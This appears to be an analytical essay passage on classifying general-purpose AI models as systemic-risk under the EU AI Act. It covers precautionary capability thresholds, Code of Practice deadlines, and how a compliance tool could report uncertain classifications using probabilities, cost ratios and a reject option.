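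OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that, after more evaluations, the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. The uncertainty had lasted 25 days. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Anthropic deals with uncertainty partly by dividing up the risk. Its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, use one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another for help with novel ones. A developer can then apply safeguards against the first kind of help without claiming that the model can also provide the second.

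These thresholds all come from companies, not the Act. Fortune (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework, which contains OpenAI's High and Critical levels, as an internal policy. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties, and its third cyber tier closely resembles the Critical level. But when it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to serious risks. A Critical rating doesn't put a model in the Act's systemic-risk class, and a model can be in the class without a High rating, so a tool that treats "High" as a synonym for "systemic risk" will misclassify models in both directions.

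### Is precaution a good rule?

The case for precaution is that proof may come too late. If OpenAI had waited until September to restrict Astra, it would have spent 25 more days developing a model with Critical cyber capabilities under weaker controls. The Code also supports precaution, as Samwald and colleagues include the precautionary principle in its recitals, particularly for risks that no one can yet assess completely from the scientific data.

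Astra shows that a precautionary rating can turn out to be right, but not how often this happens. Developers rarely have reason to prove that a model lacked a dangerous capability, so false alarms are harder to count. OpenAI also both made the precautionary judgement about Astra and later confirmed it.

That reliance on the developer is a serious weakness. OpenAI's framework describes its decisions about thresholds as "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence, which is sensible but hard for an outsider to repeat. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

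She somewhat overstates the problem for signatories. Measure 7.2 requires them to explain to the AI Office how they decided to proceed, and Measure 7.3 requires them to describe how they elicited and scored the model's performance. But Measure 10.2 requires them to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office can therefore examine their judgement, but customers and researchers mostly can't.

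Some providers' frameworks also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may consider being less cautious because a rival has already released a potentially unsafe system. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

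Precaution can also disrupt users' work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. ChatGPT users may have to review a flagged action, but when a customer's own software calls the model, the task stops. This can happen even to work unrelated to cybersecurity. These interruptions may be justified for a model that can break into well-protected systems. If a developer wrongly suspects a weaker model of having the same ability, the safeguards interrupt users' work without making anyone safer.

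Vetted access reduces the burden that model restrictions place on people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes a programme that gives legitimate defenders access to advanced cyber capabilities, and the company's work with EU and national cyber agencies. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners, which a law-firm note on Mondaq describes as the kind of staged access the Code suggests. The note also predicts that such restrictions will make AI development less open. Independent researchers will probably find it harder to get vetted than large security companies will.

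Precaution seems justified when the possible harm is severe and the restriction is temporary, as it was during Astra's 25 days. It is harder to defend as a permanent substitute for better tests.

### What a tool can list, and what a non-signatory has to show

For a signatory whose model is in the class, a tool can still list many duties without knowing what the model can do:

| Duty | Deadline | Measure |
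|---|---|---|
| Confirm the Safety and Security Framework | within four weeks of notification, and at least two weeks before release | 1.1 |
| Give the AI Office access to it | within five business days of confirmation | 1.4 |
| Assess the four specified risks | before release | 1.2 and 2.1 |
| Give the AI Office a report on the model and its risks | by release | 7.7 |
| Review the framework | at least every 12 months after release | 1.3 |
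| Send a first report on a serious incident | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | 9.3 |
| Keep the technical documentation | at least 10 years after release | 10.1 |

The deadline for an incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A tool can easily apply these rules once someone has established what happened. It can also handle exceptions. For example, a provider can have up to 15 extra business days to submit the full report on its model if it sends an interim report and the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith.

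A tool can't work out the size of the safety margin or the right safeguards from a model's class. It could supply a template, such as METR's (2025) sample framework, which is based mainly on the Code, but the provider would still have to fill in the placeholders. METR doesn't believe the sample is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a provider that adopted it unchanged would probably not meet the Code's standard.

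A provider that hasn't signed the Code has the same Article 55 duties but no agreed way of showing that it meets them. Article 55(2) requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* asks non-signatories to report how they intend to comply. The full guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with the Code's. They also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

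For a non-signatory, a tool should therefore present the table above as a point of comparison, not as a list of binding deadlines. For example, the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the periods of 2 to 15 days come from the Code. A non-signatory still has to find out what its model can do. It may decide whether a cyber risk is acceptable without using tiers, but it would have to persuade the Commission that its method is adequate.

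## How should a tool report a class it cannot settle?

A provider may have to act before anyone knows whether its model is in the systemic-risk class. A tool can help by answering three questions separately: whether to notify the Commission, whether the model is in the class, and whether the Commission is likely to designate it. Each answer should be "yes", "no" or "indeterminate". Current tools don't document such a result for systemic risk, but most of the logic is simple enough to add.

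### Separate answers

Notification depends mainly on what the provider knows or can foresee. The legal class depends on facts about the model, whether or not anyone has established them. The designation answer is a forecast of what the Commission will do. A single label hides these differences, as five hypothetical models show:

| Model | Notify now? | In the class now? | Designation likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
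| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, untested | yes | yes, unless the Commission has accepted a rebuttal | no, already in the class |
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP, matches the best models | indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP, mediocre, eighty million users | no | no | indeterminate |
| Estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, untested, few users | no | indeterminate | no |
| Compute unknown, untested, few users | indeterminate | indeterminate | no |

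"Indeterminate" covers two different problems here. In the last row, the provider lacks facts it could find. In the second row, it has the facts, but Article 52 and the Commission's guidelines conflict on notification, and there is no official test for whether a model "matches" the most advanced models. More testing won't resolve the second case, so the tool should label it an open legal question and suggest that the provider ask the AI Office.

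The designation column is the least reliable because there are no known decisions to base a forecast on. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that an internal document had de-prioritised work on the criteria for designating models. The Commission can still use the existing criteria in Annex XIII, so "no" would be too confident for a model with eighty million users. "No" is a reasonable forecast for an untested model with few users, because the Commission has little basis for designating it.

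### Finding the fact that would settle the matter

The class answer should be "yes" if any of the three routes gives a yes, and "no" only if all of them give a no. Otherwise it is "indeterminate". (If the Commission has accepted a rebuttal, that decision replaces the compute and capability answers until the facts change.)

Under this rule, a missing fact may settle the class in only one direction. If better records show that the 9.9 × 10^24 model is actually at 1.1 × 10^25, the presumption applies and the answer becomes "yes". If they show 9 × 10^24, the answer is still "indeterminate", because nobody has compared the model with the most advanced ones. To get a "no", the provider needs both a low compute figure and a clearly inferior capability result.

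A tool can find the facts that matter by setting each unknown to both ends of its plausible range and checking whether any answer changes. For the earlier run on 10,000 H100 chips, utilisation between 35% and 45% gives a total between 8.7 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP. That range spans the 10^25 threshold, so the tool should list utilisation as a fact that matters. The number of users doesn't affect the class unless the Commission acts on it, so the tool should list it only under the answer about designation.

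The tool should also estimate whether finding the fact would be worth the effort. The 9.9 × 10^24 estimate is so close to the threshold that even cutting its margin of error from 30% to 5% would probably not settle the model's class.

Each result should come with the events that make it out of date:

| Event | Answers to run again |
|---|---|
| More training, or more private synthetic data | notification and class |
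| A new capability result for this model or a leading competitor | all three |
| A delegated act that changes the compute threshold or adds benchmarks | all three |
| A delegated act that changes Annex XIII | designation |
| A sharp rise in users | designation |
| New guidelines, a court judgment or a Commission decision on the model | all three |

The two kinds of delegated act need separate entries because the Commission could adopt one without the other. Article 52(4) of the Act (European Commission online edition) lets the Commission update the Annex XIII criteria, while Article 51(3) covers the thresholds. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of the same internal document, lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities, so the threshold may well change first.

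Official interpretations can also change without a new law. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes an AI Office Q&A that covers, among other things, how classification relates to training compute. The tool has to save each answer with the facts and assumptions behind it so that it can rerun the case after such a change.

### From a compute estimate to a probability

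The estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 for a dense model with 110 billion parameters is 1% below the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30% but don't specify how likely errors of different sizes are, or how often the true figure may fall outside that margin. A tool would therefore need to assume an error distribution to calculate the probability that the model is above the threshold.

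One simple assumption is that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the estimate, and that the 30% margin is a 90% interval. The true figure would then fall within the margin nine times out of ten. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so the standard deviation is:

σ = 0.30 × 9.9 × 10^24 / 1.645 ≈ 1.81 × 10^24 FLOP

The threshold is 0.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 0.055 standard deviations, above the estimate. A normally distributed value has about a 48% chance of exceeding the threshold.

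A tool that returned "below the threshold" for this model would have a 48% chance of being wrong. The tool should label that figure as the chance that the true compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, not the chance that the model is in the class. By the same calculation, a model with an estimate of 6 × 10^24 FLOP has about a one in 8,000 chance of being over the threshold, but it could still belong in the class because of its capabilities.

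### When to raise a flag

Someone still has to decide whether 48%, or 15%, is high enough to act on. Suppose the only choice is whether to flag the model. Flagging means the provider starts preparing for the Article 55 duties and improves its evidence. It is a false alarm to flag a model that turns out to be below the threshold, and a miss not to flag one that is above it.

Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not flagging has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × F < p × M, which rearranges to:

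p > F / (F + M)

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the tool should flag any model with a probability above 1/10. Under the normal assumption, that means estimates above about 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Other cost ratios give other lines:

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Flag when the probability exceeds | Flag estimates above about |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 50% | 1.0 × 10^25 |
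| 3 times | 25% | 8.9 × 10^24 |
| 9 times | 10% | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| 19 times | 5% | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| 99 times | 1% | 7.0 × 10^24 |

Raising the ratio from 9 to 99 lowers the line by only about 14%. The 9.9 × 10^24 model gets a flag in every row except the first, and a model at 6 × 10^24 never gets one on compute alone.

A flag doesn't create a duty to notify, because that duty depends on the estimate itself, whatever the cost ratio.

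### Who should set the cost ratio

A provider that counts only its own costs will flag too few models, because it pays for a false alarm while other people bear much of the cost of a miss. Suppose, using invented figures, that preparing for duties that turn out not to apply costs €200,000, and that a missed classification carries a 5% chance of a €15 million fine. The provider's own expected cost of a miss is €750,000, or 3.75 times the cost of a false alarm, so it would flag a model once the probability that the duties apply reached 21%. If a miss also causes an expected €1.05 million of harm to the public, the ratio rises to nine and the threshold falls to 10%.

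The Commission is therefore the best body to set the ratio, since it can consider both sides and apply one figure to everyone. Because it hasn't yet done so, the tool's developer should publish a default with reasons for now, and let a provider raise the ratio but not lower it. A developer that sells to providers also has an incentive to choose a figure that suits them, so the default needs outside review.

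### Leaving a case open

The flagging rule allows only two actions. Statisticians call a method that can also decline to answer "classification with a reject option". Such a method leaves a case open when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the burden of finding out more.

The standard version is Chow's rule, published in 1970. It assigns a penalty of 1 to any error and a penalty of c, below one half, to leaving a case open. The rule returns "yes" if the probability is above 1 − c, returns "no" if it is below c, and otherwise leaves the case open. With c = 0.2, it leaves open any case with a probability from 20% to 80%.

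A miss does more harm here than a false alarm, so the open range extends closer to 0% than to 100%. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss 9 and a proper investigation 0.3, and let p be the probability that the model is in the class. Answering "no" has a lower expected loss than investigating only if 9p < 0.3, which means p is below about 3%. Answering "yes" has a lower expected loss only if 1 − p < 0.3, which means p is above 70%. Training-compute estimates between about 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP fall in the open range. The part above 10^25 has little practical use, because the provider must notify on such an estimate anyway and should treat the model as in the class until better records show otherwise.

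*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of a cutoff the probability is on. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, but with c = 0.2, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Likewise, the tool only needs to establish that 48% is well inside the open range.

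The rule also requires knowing how bad each kind of error is and how bad it is to leave a case open. *MOBA* (2019) describes an alternative for people who don't know this: cap the share of cases left open and minimise errors within that limit. This could suit a regulator sorting hundreds of models with limited staff. It makes little sense for a provider with one model, because the cap has nothing to do with whether the evidence on that model is good enough.

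### Checking the probabilities

A tool's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often models turn out to be over the threshold. For example, about one in ten of the models it puts at 10% should be over. A tool that gives every model the average rate can be well calibrated and still useless, so a good tool must also separate likely cases from unlikely ones.

Calibration is hard to check with so few models. If a perfectly calibrated tool gives each of twenty models a 10% chance of being over the threshold, there is still a 12% chance that none of them is. Estimating the true rate to within five percentage points would take about 140 such models. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had only 33 models above the threshold, and most were not close to it.

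Official classifications don't help much for checking a tool. Even once the Commission publishes its list, most entries will presumably come from providers' own notifications, so a tool could match the list perfectly and still miss the same models the providers missed.

Testing the parts separately is more practical. For compute, a provider can compare its estimate from before training with its final count. If the normal assumption is right, about nine in ten final counts should be within 30% of the first estimate. The Commission could make this comparison across companies, but it mostly sees models whose providers expected them to cross the threshold, not models expected to stay just below it. The final count is also an estimate, so a mistake such as omitting discarded synthetic samples could affect both figures and go unnoticed.

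A tester can check how the tool handles missing facts without using official classes. The tester takes a model with published parameter and token counts, such as Llama 3 405B, and deletes the token count. The tool should return "indeterminate" and prompt for the count. When the tester puts it back, the answer should change to "yes".

To test the tool's legal judgement, several lawyers could classify the same written cases independently. The expected answer would be theirs if they agree and "indeterminate" if they split. This measures agreement with lawyers, who may all be wrong, but it is better than letting the tool's developer write both the rules and the expected answers.

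The score should count open cases as well as errors. Suppose one tool classifies 60 of 100 cases and misses three systemic-risk models, while another classifies 95 and misses twelve. If each miss counts as 9 and each open case as 0.3, as above, the first tool scores 3 × 9 + 40 × 0.3 = 39 and the second scores 12 × 9 + 5 × 0.3 = 109.5, where lower is better. The first tool is much better, although a buyer might find it less impressive because it leaves more cases open.

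### Certification and risk scores

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to quantify risk under the Act. Both mainly cover AI systems, and neither provides a method for classifying models.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) adapts the way aviation authorities certify aircraft software. An authority first sets a maximum failure rate and the range of inputs over which it applies. The developer then makes many small random changes to sample inputs and records how confident the system is in its leading wrong answer. If these confidence scores follow a normal distribution, possibly after rescaling, the method calculates how often such a change would cause an error and puts an upper bound on the overall rate. The system passes if the bound is within the authority's limit. The developer has to repeat the test after a material update.

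Most of this doesn't apply to the systemic-risk class. Article 51(1)(a) concerns how capable a model is compared with the best ones, not how often it fails, and no authority has set a failure rate for models. The method also excludes malicious attacks, which are central to cyber offence and weapons risks. The normality condition often fails for language models when the changes are random typing errors. In two comparisons the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true values, but without normality the developer loses the formal guarantee. Levy and Perl list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem.

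The method is demanding even for the systems it was designed for. The paper's example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure per billion operating hours, and it suggests using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, to calculate the sample size. Getting the margin of error down to one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10^18 samples, or roughly 73,000 years at a million tests per second. The paper acknowledges that the bound is conservative and reports no measured failure rate for the braking system.

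Their order of work is worth copying, though. The authority makes the value judgement publicly before anyone runs the test. If the cost ratio were also set publicly, before a provider knows its own estimate, it would be much harder to adjust to get a preferred result.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) starts from the Act's definition of risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Its approach requires an assessor to define the harmful event, estimate its probability, choose a severity scale and decide how to combine probability and severity. For AI systems, the assessor also has to weigh the result against the system's purpose and the burden of regulation. Article 51 contains no such weighing, so a low risk score can't take a model out of the class. A provider could use a low score as supporting evidence in a rebuttal,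 but would still have to show that the score didn't depend on safeguards.

Their point about defining the event does apply here. A 40% chance of rain can mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that it will rain for 40% of the day. The tool's 48% is similarly ambiguous because it covers only the training done or planned so far. If the provider plans to fine-tune the model later with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the estimated lifetime total rises to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP and the chance of crossing the threshold rises to about 52%. The notification answer also changes to "yes", since the provider can already foresee the result.

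Gasiola and colleagues also warn that multiplying probability by severity can make an extreme but unlikely harm look minor, and they argue that the Act implies looking at severity first. The flagging rule has the same weakness if the tool uses one cost ratio for every model. The tool could instead raise the ratio to 99 for any model that has shown, for example, strong offensive cyber skills. It would then flag such a model at an estimate of 7.5 × 10^24, even though its chance of being over the threshold is only about 3%.

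### Objections

A compliance officer with a release date wants to know what to do, and the tool can give her a next step even when two of its three answers are "indeterminate", because several open answers can lead to the same step. For the 9.9 × 10^24 model, the tool could report "Do not notify yet. Compare the model with the leading ones, and recount the compute before any more training." Busy people may treat "indeterminate" as "no", so software that controls releases should hold a flagged case until a named person has signed it off.

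A probability can also look more exact than it is. When the calculation assumes a bell curve, "47.8%" is too precise and "about half" is enough. But a tool that leaves the probability out still makes an assumption. If it compares 9.9 with 10 and prints "no", it in effect treats the estimate as exact, which is less realistic than any of the assumptions below.

The objection about convenient assumptions is more serious. Gasiola and colleagues call the practice "risk hacking", and their example is a provider that collects little data on harm and then reports a probability of zero because it has observed none. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. For compute, that would look like this:

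| Assumption about the 30% margin | Chance that the 9.9 × 10^24 model is over | Estimate at which the chance reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, 90% interval | 48% | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| Normal, 95% interval | 47% | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Normal, one standard deviation | 49% | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| All values within the margin equally likely | 48% | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| As in the first row, but true figures average 10% above the estimates | 69% | 7.5 × 10^24 |

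The choice of distribution does not affect whether the 9.9 × 10^24 model is flagged at 10%. It matters only for estimates between about 7.2 × 10^24 and 8.4 × 10^24. Within that range, the tool should show all the results and flag the model if any of them would trigger a flag. The last row matters most, because consistent undercounting changes the probability far more than the shape of the curve does. A provider could still manipulate inputs such as utilisation, and no choice of distribution would reveal that.

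The tool's answer binds nobody. If a provider's replies are insufficient, the Commission can carry out its own evaluation of the model, as Mondaq explains. But a dated record of the facts, assumptions and answers could help the provider. Under the procedural rules published on EUR-Lex, the Commission must let the provider respond to its preliminary findings and submit evidence before imposing a fine. The provider could use the record to support a claim that it took an unsettled result seriously and wasn't negligent. But the record would help the Commission's case if the tool had put the chance that the model was in the systemic-risk class at about half and the provider did nothing.
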